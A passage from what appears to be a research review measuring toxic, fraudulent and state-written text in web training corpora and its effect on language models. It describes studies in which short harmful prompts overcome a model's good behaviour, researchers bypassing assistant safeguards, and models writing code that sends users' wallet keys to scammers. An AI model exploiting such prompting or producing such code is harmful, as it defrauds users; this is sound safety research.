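About 3.9% of pages in FineWeb are toxic, almost as high a share as Common Crawl's 4.1%, even though FineWeb has gone through many filters. Toxic sexual content is less common in FineWeb (0.9% of pages, compared with 2.2% in Common Crawl), as expected given its blocklist of adult sites. But pages that are toxic in other ways are more common (3.0%, compared with 1.9%).

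The removal of shopping pages helps explain this rise. Mendu and colleagues sorted the pages by subject and found relatively more shopping in Common Crawl, and more news, health and law in C4 and FineWeb. Filters that favour good prose discard product lists, so articles, including harmful ones, make up a larger share of what remains.

The increase is largest for self-inflicted harm, from 0.9% to 1.6%. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91% of the toxic pages in that category, and people write articles about both. TTP was also least precise in this category, so some of the 1.6% may be ordinary diet advice. Among pages that promote illegal activities, 47% concern smuggling and 33% hacking.

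Some statements in the text of the paper don't match its table:

- Mendu and colleagues write that pornography makes up 78% of Common Crawl's toxic content. The table implies that all toxic sexual content makes up about 54% (2.2 of 4.1 points). They may have meant 78% of the sexual category.
- They say that topical pages are more common in C4 and FineWeb than in Common Crawl for every harm except sexual content. In the table, topical sexual content is also more common in FineWeb, at 1.4% against 0.5%.
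- They say that toxic content remains notable in C4 and FineWeb "(0.45% & 0.29%)", but no pair of figures for the two corpora fits. These may be C4's shares of toxic sexual and hateful pages, which the table would round to 0.5% and 0.3%.

None of this changes the totals, which the text and the table report alike. The table is the better source for everything else.

### Searching for phrases

A sample of a million pages would probably miss a kind of page that occurs once in every ten million, even though a corpus of ten billion pages would contain a thousand of them. To avoid this problem, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a searchable index of whole corpora. They indexed about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from a version of the multilingual corpus FineWeb-2 that the SwissAI project had filtered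 for its language model.

A phrase search for entries from a dictionary of slurs and curses matched an average of 7,590 documents per entry in German, 7,607 in French, 5,887 in Italian and 21 in the tiny Swiss German corpus. These averages don't show what share of documents is harmful in any of the four languages, because one document can match several entries and the dictionary had 75 entries for French but only 24 for Italian.

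The counts for the large languages may also be too low. Elasticsearch, the software behind the index, stops counting at 10,000 matches by default. In these languages, searches that allowed for misspellings averaged between about 8,600 and 9,400 matches, which suggests that many of them hit this limit. Some of the phrase searches may have hit it too.

A matching phrase reveals little about the page it appears on. A search for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" found a mug with the phrase printed on it. In an English corpus, a search for "transtrenders", a derogatory word for some transgender people, found the website of an investment firm called Transtrend and an essay urging people to stop using the word. Of the top five results for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism", one asserted the claim in its headline, one rejected it outright, and three were about court cases on the subject,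 including one that reported a ruling against the claim.

Maini and colleagues propose that every corpus come with a "data safety report card". One half of the card shows what share of a sample of pages received each of their safety scores, from 0 to 5. Most of the web text they scored got a 0. The other half shows how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens.

Their phrase lists have the same weakness as the slur dictionary. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", "give up" and "do it yourself", so it would match crisis-support pages and home-improvement guides. The list for hate includes "hate speech", a term that critics of hate speech often use. Pages with safer scores did contain fewer of the listed phrases, and the card could be useful for comparing versions of one corpus, but it would be misleading as a count of harmful text.

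The scores can also be too high. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Maini and colleagues tried as a scorer, gave 4 out of 5 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. They chose another model, but combined it with a small classifier. They kept the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to missed pages. This is sensible for a filter, but using the same scores to estimate prevalence would give too high a figure.

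### Why the figures don't show a trend

| Study | Corpus | Sample | Tool and threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | OpenWebText | About 8 million documents | Perspective, 0.5 | 2.1% toxic |
| Gehman and colleagues | WebText | About 8 million documents | Perspective, 0.5 | 4.3% toxic |
| Gehman and colleagues | BooksCorpus | 100,000 sentences | Perspective, 0.5 | 9.1% of sentences toxic |
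| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | 5.8 million pages | DELIMIT | 5.24% hate speech |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | 5.8 million pages | HateSonar | 4.02% hate speech |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | 5.8 million pages | Hateful terms, 3 or more | 6.38% hate speech |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | 5.8 million pages | Sexual terms, 3 or more | 1.36% sexual content |
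| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | 1 million pages | TTP with GPT-4o | 4.1% toxic, 3.4% topical |
| Mendu and colleagues | C4 | 1 million pages | TTP with GPT-4o | 2.1% toxic, 6.8% topical |
| Mendu and colleagues | FineWeb | 1 million pages | TTP with GPT-4o | 3.9% toxic, 10.6% topical |
| Maini and colleagues | FineWeb | Sample of pages | Safety score, 0 to 5 | Most pages scored 0 |
| Altemir Marinas and colleagues | FineWeb-2, German | Whole corpus | 53 slurs and curses | 7,590 matches per entry |
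| Altemir Marinas and colleagues | FineWeb-2, French | Whole corpus | 75 slurs and curses | 7,607 matches per entry |
| Altemir Marinas and colleagues | FineWeb-2, Italian | Whole corpus | 24 slurs and curses | 5,887 matches per entry |

The table is roughly in order of publication, but it can't be read as a history. The drop in hate speech estimates from about 5% of Common Crawl in 2021 to 0.2% in 2025 doesn't show that hate speech became rarer, and the estimates of 2% to about 4% for toxic text in general don't show that its share stayed stable.

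Perspective flagged 2.1% of OpenWebText and TTP flagged 2.1% of C4, but the two figures measure different things. Perspective detects rudeness, so it would flag a film review full of swearing and could easily miss a politely worded guide to smuggling. TTP should flag the guide and pass the review. The two tools might flag very few of the same pages, even in the same corpus.

The dates of the studies also differ from the dates of the text. Mendu and colleagues published their count of C4 in 2025, but the pages in C4 come from April 2019 and are older than those Luccioni and Viviano examined in 2021. FineWeb combines 96 web snapshots from many years. To measure a trend, researchers would have to run the same tool and threshold over successive snapshots of one crawl.

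Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. One study used the same model and prompt to label both C4 and FineWeb, so its finding that C4 contains a smaller share of toxic pages is very probably correct.

### From shares to amounts

Two percent of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so a toxic share of 3.9% would be 585 billion, nearly four times the size of C4. These conversions assume that toxic pages are as long as other pages, which may be wrong. Dodge and colleagues found that the documents removed by C4's word list were much longer than average, but many pornographic pages are probably short.

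The toxic share of a corpus and the total amount of toxic text in it can change at very different rates. C4 has 156 billion tokens, so its toxic share of 2.1% amounts to about 3.3 billion tokens. FineWeb's toxic share is not quite double C4's, but it contains about 180 times as much toxic text because it is so much larger.

Filtering can also reduce the number of toxic documents far more than it reduces their share of the corpus. C4 began as 1.1 billion English documents. If 4.1% of them were toxic, as in Mendu and colleagues' sample of Common Crawl, about 45 million were toxic. The finished corpus has 365 million documents, of which 2.1%, or 7.7 million, are toxic. The filters would then have removed 83% of the toxic documents and about two thirds of the harmless ones, halving the toxic share. This is a rough estimate, because the sample may come from different Common Crawl snapshots than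 C4 does.

The share of toxic text matters most if a model's behaviour follows the proportions of its training text. If a model only needs a certain number of examples to learn a pattern, even C4's 3.3 billion toxic tokens may be plenty.

### Pages that discuss harm without promoting it

The raw web text in Common Crawl has 0.8 topical pages (pages that only discuss one of the five harms) for every toxic page (one that promotes a harm). The ratio is higher in the two filtered corpora, at 3.2 in C4 and 2.7 in FineWeb.

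Pornography accounts for much of Common Crawl's low ratio of topical to toxic pages, since there are about four toxic sexual pages for every topical one. For hate and violence, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about 6 to 1 in Common Crawl, 9 to 1 in C4 and 12 to 1 in FineWeb. Many pages discuss wars, riots and racism, but few endorse them. Self-inflicted harm is the exception in FineWeb, with more toxic pages (1.6%) than topical ones (1.3%).

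TTP's test results allow a rough check on these ratios. Suppose it labels 21% of toxic pages as topical, the share it missed in the test. Suppose it also labels 9% of topical pages as toxic, the test rate if all its false alarms were topical pages. The true ratios would then be about 0.5 in Common Crawl, 3.9 in C4 and 3.0 in FineWeb. Errors of this size wouldn't change the order of the corpora or the gap between raw and filtered text.

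The ratios give some support to the reply that much text about harm also condemns it, but less than they seem to. Mendu and colleagues define topical text to include neutral documentation as well as criticism and advice. A wire report of the death toll from a bombing is topical, and so is a clinical guideline on eating disorders, though neither expresses disapproval. Nobody has divided the topical pages into those that condemn a harm and those that only describe it, so FineWeb could contain at most about 2.7 condemning pages for every toxic one.

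The number of topical pages doesn't show how much prosocial text there is either. At least 85% of FineWeb's pages are neither toxic nor topical, and these would include any letter of thanks or story about a generous neighbour, along with recipes and printer manuals. None of these studies tried to separate kind pages from harmless ones. Millidge's premise that human text displays care and honesty densely may well be true, but there is still no measurement of this to compare with the 3.9%.

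## Scams, manipulation guides and covert persuasion

Manipulative text is probably the most poorly counted kind of antisocial text, because it is usually polite and Perspective API scores rudeness. A scam letter may even express concern and offer help, so a count of caring text based on tone would include it.

Rudeness is also visible in the words themselves, whereas deception depends on facts outside the text. A review by someone who never bought the product can match an honest one word for word, so no classifier can identify it as fake from the review alone.

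### Practising, teaching and exposing manipulation

Phishing pages, fake reviews and deceptive propaganda are written to manipulate their readers. Fraud guides, seduction manuals that recommend coercion, and some books on gaining power over other people teach manipulation. Consumer warnings, court records and psychological research describe how manipulation works so that people can recognise, punish or study it.

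The same letter could be used to commit fraud, teach it or expose it, depending on where it appears. Suppose it claims to come from a bank's security department and asks a customer to move her savings. On a website that imitates the bank's own, it is an attempt to defraud whoever reads it. Swindlers could also share it as a template on a forum where they trade advice, and the police could quote it in a warning, or a court in a judgment.

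All three copies of the letter have the same wording, so only the surrounding text or the website shows what role each one plays. A tool that scores short passages, such as Perspective, would give them all the same score.

Text that teaches manipulation or fraud can be hard to tell from text that exposes it, even when read in full. An author can sell a book about office power struggles as a manual for ambitious people or as a defence against them, with much the same advice. A detailed fraud warning also gives a would-be swindler some idea of how the scheme works. A sensible label would therefore depend on what the text recommends, since the information may be much the same in both kinds.

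### Fraud guides among "illegal activities"

The closest thing to a count of manipulation guides is Mendu and colleagues' "illegal activities" category, which covers 0.9% of FineWeb's pages. It includes detailed guides to financial fraud, but also pages promoting dark-web markets, instructions for doxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them), hacking and smuggling.

Mendu and colleagues don't give a figure for fraud. Smuggling and hacking make up 80% of the toxic pages in the category, which leaves 20% for everything else. If the topics don't overlap and the same split holds in FineWeb, fraud guides are at most about 0.18% of its pages, or up to 27 billion tokens if the pages are of average length. The true share could be higher, because phishing guides could easily have been counted as hacking.

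Some other manipulative text, such as health disinformation and political radicalisation, comes under the scheme's category of ideological harm. The scheme has no category for legal manipulation, but the classifier catches some of it. For example, it labelled as toxic a published snippet that tells readers to frighten a man with a false claim of pregnancy. The 3.9% of FineWeb pages that count as toxic therefore include some manipulation guides, but the published figures don't show how many.

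### Scam addresses in code written by models

Phishing pages are hard to recognise from their text, but security companies keep lists of their addresses. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) used two of these lists to test whether models had learned material from scam sites.

In one reported case from November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on the trading platform pump.fun. The platform offered no official way for programs to place trades. Scammers had invented a fake service for doing so and posted documentation for it, written like an ordinary technical manual, on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. ChatGPT's program sent the private key to the user's cryptocurrency wallet to the scammers' address, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it.

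To find out how common such cases are, Chen and colleagues began with lists of 187,555 and 119,828 scam addresses, of which 28,570 pages were still readable. Language models turned the visible text of these pages into more than 265,000 programming requests that a developer might make. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote over a million programs in response. The researchers counted a web address in the code as malicious if any of three security services flagged it. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

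Ordinary programmers would see a lower rate, because Chen and colleagues modelled every request on a scam page. They then made the test harder by selecting 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code. About a quarter of these named a scam site. Of seven models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote malicious code for the smallest share of the requests (12.9%) and DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 for the largest (47.3%). Gemini did best partly because its content filter blocked 40% of the requests. Chen and colleagues describe these results as a stress test and warn against reading them as natural rates. Newer models have since replaced most of the systems they tested.

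OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 malicious programs that Chen and colleagues gave it, and the moderation model Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. A program that gives a thief access to a wallet contains no threats or insults, and often the address is the only sign that it is malicious.

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated training data on a large scale. Some contamination is very likely, since the models wrote these addresses without searching the web. But the experiment can't show how much scam text the training data contains. A model might have learned an address from one widely copied page or from thousands of pages. It might also have seen the address in a warning about the scam, or guessed a plausible name that a scammer had already registered. The two address lists can't be the only source, because many of the malicious addresses were on neither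 list, even when the request mentioned no scam site.

### State media counted by outlet

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media in the training corpus FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. The researchers searched for 1,183 web addresses belonging to such outlets and found 118 million pages in 114 languages.

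In English, these outlets supplied about 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each web snapshot. Their share was far higher in some languages with little text online. The last column below is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all pages that come from government-controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | Controlled share of all pages |
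|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Norwegian and Uyghur both have a high share of state media, but all of the Norwegian state media pages come from independent broadcasters. The total share of state media is therefore a poor guide to propaganda.

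In English, controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus rose only from about 0.14% in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025. Their share of state media pages rose much more, from 39% to 93%, as state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. According to Li and colleagues, the sharp rise in the share of state media pages after 2024 came mostly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers, while the number of controlled pages changed much less.

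The labels can also change. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings of State Media Monitor, a database of such outlets, to articles from every year. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled, so even a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share of English state media would have risen from 33% to 82%.

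Counting by outlet treats all articles from a controlled outlet the same, including football results. It also can't detect slanted wording. In English, Russian state outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia had "annexed" it. Both phrases are polite, and a reader needs to know some history to judge them.

### State-written text that travels under other names

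A government's text can also appear on sites with no visible link to the government. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched for such text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

The researchers started with 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers that they could trace to scripts from the Chinese government. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows users officially approved news. They then compared sequences of five words to find documents in CulturaX that shared long passages with either collection. People who checked the matches generally suspected copying.

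The search matched 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher, between 3.3% and 24%, among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. It was close to the average for documents about football and the weather.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so counting by site would have flagged just 0.2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Li and colleagues' count by outlet also gave 0.2% for state media in the Chinese part of FineWeb-2. The agreement may be partly luck, because the corpora and definitions differ, but a list of state outlets can clearly miss most of the text a state has written.

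CulturaX is an open corpus, and commercial developers may use different data. Waight and colleagues therefore gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state-written articles. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models had trained on some of the same wording.

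Some of this text may not count as manipulative. Many of the articles may be accurate, and those on an openly official app don't hide their source. But a commercial newspaper that prints a government script as its own reporting deceives readers about who wrote it, even if every fact is right. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it just to attack media they oppose.

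The 1.64% figure could be too low or too high as a measure of manipulation. Waight and colleagues point out that they tracked only some of the ways China's government shapes what people write, so they probably missed a good deal of state-influenced text. But a foreign newspaper that quotes a long passage to criticise it would also count as a match.

Some campaigns publish so much text that some of it is likely to end up in training data. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on Pravda, a Moscow-based disinformation network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They mention the network as a threat to training data but didn't measure how many of its articles are in FineWeb.

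### What a count of manipulation guides would need

Neither these studies nor the earlier counts of toxic and hateful text give a separate figure for text that teaches manipulation. Measuring it would first require a definition that covers legal manipulation. A text could count as teaching manipulation if it recommends deceiving, pressuring or exploiting people and explains how. That would include a manual of coercive seduction and exclude most advice on negotiating a salary. For text that practises manipulation, a useful test is whether it would still work if readers knew who wrote it and why. A phishing letter would stop working, unlike an honest advertisement.

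The next requirement is a set of hand-labelled pages. Besides the text, annotators would need information such as the page's address, lists of known scam sites and any evidence of who wrote the page. They would also disagree fairly often. Mendu and colleagues' two experts reached an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement would probably be lower for manipulation, because manipulators hide their intentions.

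The labelled set would have to be much larger than existing ones. Mendu and colleagues' test set had only 21 pages that promoted illegal activities of any kind. With so few examples, their classifier's recall of 0.77 is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. With 400 examples, the uncertainty would fall to about 4 points.

Finding 400 manipulation guides would take some work, because if one page in a thousand teaches manipulation, 10,000 random pages would contain only about ten. Researchers could first use a broad classifier to pick out likely pages, as Mendu and colleagues did, but they would also need to check the pages it rejected. Mendu and colleagues' broad prompt rejected about 950,000 of a million pages. If reviewers read 3,000 of the rejected pages and found no guides, the true rate among rejected pages could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. That would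 mean about 950 missed guides, nearly as many as the 1,000 that the whole million pages would contain at a rate of one in a thousand.

The count would also need separate error rates for text that practises manipulation, text that teaches it and text that exposes it. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages that teach manipulation and 10,000 that expose it. A classifier that finds 80% of the teaching pages and mislabels 5% of the exposing pages as guides would report 1,300 guides, of which 500 would be warnings, court reports or research.

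Finally, researchers would have to decide how to count duplicates and long documents. FineWeb keeps duplicates from different snapshots, and Li and colleagues' count of state media pages falls from 118 million to 58 million without them. The larger number is more useful for estimating how often a text appears in training, and the smaller one for estimating how many different texts there are. Length matters because many manipulation manuals are books. A 100,000-word manual would count as one document but contain about as much text as 300 average documents in C4.

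## Knowing harmful text, producing it and being disposed to it

Training a model on thousands of phishing letters can affect it in four ways:

- The model can recognise phishing, so it answers correctly when a user asks whether an email is a scam.
- It is able to write a convincing phishing letter, whether or not it ever does so.
- It writes one when the context suggests it, for instance when a prompt opens like a phishing letter.
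- It tends to deceive people even when nothing in the context suggests deception.

Someone can know harmful text and be able to produce it without being disposed to do so. A fraud investigator, for example, can recognise phishing letters and could write a good one, but has no tendency to send them. The dispute over human values is mostly about dispositions, whereas the usual experiments on base models measure what the models write in a given context.

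### Recognising harm without producing it

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on the activations of LLaMA 7B, an early base model from Meta. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. The classifier distinguished statements showing desirable versions of 100 behaviours, such as agreeableness and a desire for power, from statements showing undesirable versions, with an average accuracy of 95%. This shows that the activations contain information about the difference, but not that the model uses it when it writes.

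In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated recognising harmful text from producing it by disabling parts of several assistants. They bypassed the assistants' safeguards to collect harmful answers, then estimated how much each parameter (one of the billions of numbers that training adjusts) contributed to those answers. They set to zero the parameters that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, about one parameter in every 100,000 to 200,000. The altered assistants gave far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks designed to get past refusals, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

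A little further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the model had kept the knowledge behind them. The separation was also much clearer in post-trained assistants than in base models. Removing a base model's ability to write harmful text does more damage to its other abilities, probably because it uses largely the same skills to write harmful and harmless text.

### Why prediction teaches a model to match the context

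In pretraining, a model does best when it gives each continuation the probability that it has in the training text. Suppose 30% of the texts that begin with a certain phrase continue with an insult. If the model gives the insult a probability of q, its average loss at that point is

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.3. A prudish model that set q at 1% would have a loss of 1.39, compared with 0.61 for the accurate model. A model biased towards abuse, with q at 90%, would do worse still, at 1.64. Training therefore corrects a model for being too polite as well as for being too abusive.

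The right value of q depends on all the preceding text. It might be 90% after a page of ranting and close to zero after a thank-you note. A model can lower its loss by using every clue about the kind of text it is continuing, such as tone, spelling and layout. Training on prediction therefore teaches a model to continue each text in its own manner. When there is no context, the best prediction reflects the overall mix of text in the corpus.

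### A mixture of harmful and harmless text

Wolf and colleagues put this in mathematical form by treating a model's output as a mixture of two distributions:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ produces harmful text, P₊ produces everything else, and α is the weight on P₋ when there is no prompt. For a base model that imitates its corpus accurately, α is the harmful share of the corpus. Wolf and colleagues call P₊ "well-behaved", but for a web corpus it would include a lot of neutral text, such as recipes and product pages, as well as kind text.

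A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds on P₋ after a prompt are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt).

If α is 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a prompt 49 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊ makes them even.

To see how much text this takes, suppose that each token of the prompt favours P₋ by a fixed amount d, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). After n tokens the likelihood ratio is e^(dn), and the odds are even when

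n = ln((1 − α)/α) / d.

If d is 0.5, each token is about 1.65 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. The odds become even after about 8 tokens when α is 2%, and after about 13 when α is 0.2%. The table shows how the weight on P₋ changes as the prompt gets longer.

| Tokens of harmful prompt | α = 2% | α = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 75% | 23% |
| 15 | 97% | 78% |
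| 20 | 99.8% | 98% |

Cutting the harmful share of a corpus tenfold therefore reduces unprompted harm tenfold, but a user who wants harmful text needs a prompt only about five tokens longer to get it. By the same formula, the prompt would have to be just over one token longer for a model trained on C4, with a toxic share of 2.1%, than for one trained on FineWeb, with 3.9%.

Wolf and colleagues proved a more general result. They measured evidence by the sentence, with β as the least that a sentence drawn from P₋ favours P₋ on average, and they scored behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Under their assumptions, some prompt of

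(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences brings the model's score within ε of the score of P₋. This holds for any α above zero, and the length of the prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. A developer who makes harmful behaviour a million times rarer adds about 14/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs.

Wolf and colleagues then estimated these quantities for Llama 2 13B Chat, a post-trained model from 2023. Nobody can extract the real P₋ from a model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that instead. The estimates of α were all below one in 60 million, yet about three sentences of disagreeable text were enough to make the model disagreeable. They conjecture that post-training made the bad behaviour much rarer but also easier to distinguish from the model's other behaviour, so each sentence of the prompt had more effect.

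For the base version of the same model, β was only 1 to 2 nats per sentence. If a sentence has 10 to 20 tokens, that is 0.05 to 0.2 nats per token, well below the 0.5 assumed above. With d at 0.1, the odds would be even after 39 tokens if α is 2% and after 62 if it is 0.2%. The tenfold cut in α would add only 23 tokens, or a sentence or two. These estimates are rough, and in practice the base model began making undesirable statements after a single sentence.

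### Where the mixture model fails

The small effect of a tenfold cut depends on every token adding as much evidence as the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar model on personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with up to 128 questions answered in character, then measured the probability that it would answer the next one in character too. This rose slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off, as a mixture model predicts. Their fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, so later examples counted for less than early ones.

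Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where the evidence after n sentences grows as n^(1−η) for some η between 0 and 1. If the same rule holds for tokens, with η at 0.5 and d still at 0.5, the odds reach even after 61 tokens when α is 2% and after 155 when it is 0.2%. The tenfold cut in α then adds 94 tokens instead of five, so filtering would protect much better against harmful prompts than the simple formula implies. Bigelow and colleagues studied post-trained models and counted examples rather than tokens, so their results don't establish η for a base model continuing web text.

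Gehman and colleagues split each of 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText in half and scored both halves for toxicity. The two scores had a very slight negative correlation (−0.08), so a toxic first half did not make a toxic second half more likely in their sample. This is probably partly because they drew equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and a sentence can score high because of either half. The halves may well be positively correlated in ordinary text.

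Topical text creates a different problem because it shares much of its vocabulary with harmful text. Mendu and colleagues found that 0.3% of FineWeb pages promoted hate or violence and 3.5% discussed them without promoting them. If a prompt makes it certain that a page is about hate or violence but gives no hint of the author's attitude, the chance that the page promotes them rises from 0.3% to about 8%. After that, only signs of the author's attitude will raise it further, not more words on the subject. A model that misses those signs will confuse the two kinds of page, just as classifiers do.

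P₋ also covers more than one kind of writing. A racist opening makes more racism likely but barely changes the chance of phishing, so each kind of harm has its own α, smaller than the total, and its own telltale phrases.

The mixture assumes that a text stays in one component throughout, but a news report may quote a death threat and then return to the court proceedings. A model's own output also becomes part of the context. In a conversation, an assistant's refusal is evidence for P₊, so in Wolf and colleagues' result for conversations, the attacker must write more to outweigh it.

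### Five early models, with and without prompts

Gehman and colleagues' 2020 study is still the clearest comparison of prompted and unprompted toxicity, though its models are now outdated. It covers GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL, a model that writes in the style of whatever label comes before the text. The study used a web-page label for the version it calls CTRL and a Wikipedia label for CTRL-WIKI, whose unprompted text was much less toxic than the other models'.

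When the models wrote from only a start marker or a label, toxicity seemed to depend more on the kind of text they imitated than on their size. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1 or the version of GPT-2 in the study, but its unprompted toxicity was similar to GPT-2's. Gehman and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's.

In the prompted test, the prompts were the first halves of the 100,000 sentences and averaged about 12 tokens. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API.

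| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL-WIKI | 82% | 44% |

CTRL-WIKI lost most of its advantage once it had a prompt. By Gehman and colleagues' own description of the setup, it was the same model as CTRL with a different label, yet they found the result surprising because, they write, the model had trained on just Wikipedia. The label worked like a few words of context in favour of P₊, which was enough to make unprompted text milder, but a dozen toxic tokens largely outweighed it. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that an instruction to behave well at the start of a prompt delayed bad behaviour by about one sentence. The CTRL-WIKI result therefore supports the mixture model, but it doesn't show how a model trained only on Wikipedia would respond to a toxic prompt.

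The rates of around 50% after non-toxic prompts are the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a model would reach 50% with 2.7% of its continuations toxic. For GPT-2's 88% after toxic prompts, the equivalent is about 8%. The 2.7% and 8% figures are minimum estimates, because some prompts are much riskier than others, which makes the true average higher.

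Half of the original sentences scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but only about 22,000 of the prompts taken from them did, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences. A perfect predictor would often continue these prompts with something toxic, because the original writers did.

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models wrote at least one passage that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of". A model that predicts text well will predict speech after an opening quotation mark, and quoted speech is often ruder than the prose around it.

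### HAVOC and the 76% figure

Perspective mostly detects rudeness, so Gehman and colleagues' results cover only part of what a model can learn from harmful text. Mendu and colleagues built a broader test, HAVOC, from 10,376 snippets of the web pages they had labelled for five kinds of harm. They had a language model cut each snippet at the point most likely to draw out harmful text. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then generated one 200-token continuation of each opening, using the most likely next token at every step.

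A result counted as a "leak" if Mendu and colleagues' classifier, TTP, labelled it toxic. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Kind of harm | Safe openings | "Passive" leaks | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 1.0% | 7.3% | 64.8% |
| Ideological harm | 1.8% | 13.7% | 60.5% |
| Sexual content | 1.4% | 10.7% | 79.9% |
| Illegal activities | 2.0% | 10.5% | 73.8% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 2.5% | 14.8% | 72.0% |
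| Any of the five | 9.6% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

Mendu and colleagues define passive leaks as those that follow either safe or topical openings, but their figures don't fit that definition. For hate and violence, the overall leak rate was 3.7%, lower than both the passive rate and the rate for toxic openings. An average can't be lower than all its parts, so the passive column probably covers only topical openings.

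Across all openings and harms, 26.8% of results were leaks, but this figure depends heavily on the mix of openings in the test. For the rates in the bottom row to average 26.8%, 23% to 26% of the openings must have been toxic, and those openings account for 17 to 20 of the 26.8 percentage points. A test with half as many toxic openings would have given a much lower total for the same models.

The 76% figure also has a flaw, because TTP judged the opening and the continuation together. A harmless continuation of a guide to fraud could still count as a leak because the guide itself was toxic. The 76% is therefore better read as the share of toxic openings that stayed toxic after the model continued them. In the other 24%, the continuation changed the label. For example, a Gemma model continued the snippet about faking a pregnancy with a warning about the damage this could do, which made the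 whole passage topical.

Leaks after harmless openings are better evidence that a model introduced harm itself, but some of them are dubious too. In one published example, the opening claims that microwaves damage DNA, and the model adds an irrelevant sentence about European women being reserved. TTP labelled the opening topical but the combined text toxic. It is unclear why the label changed, but the model had hardly added a harmful idea about microwaves.

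Leak rates were similar across the six models, which came from three developers. One would expect this if such responses to context are a general result of learning to predict web text.

### Newer base models and their assistant versions

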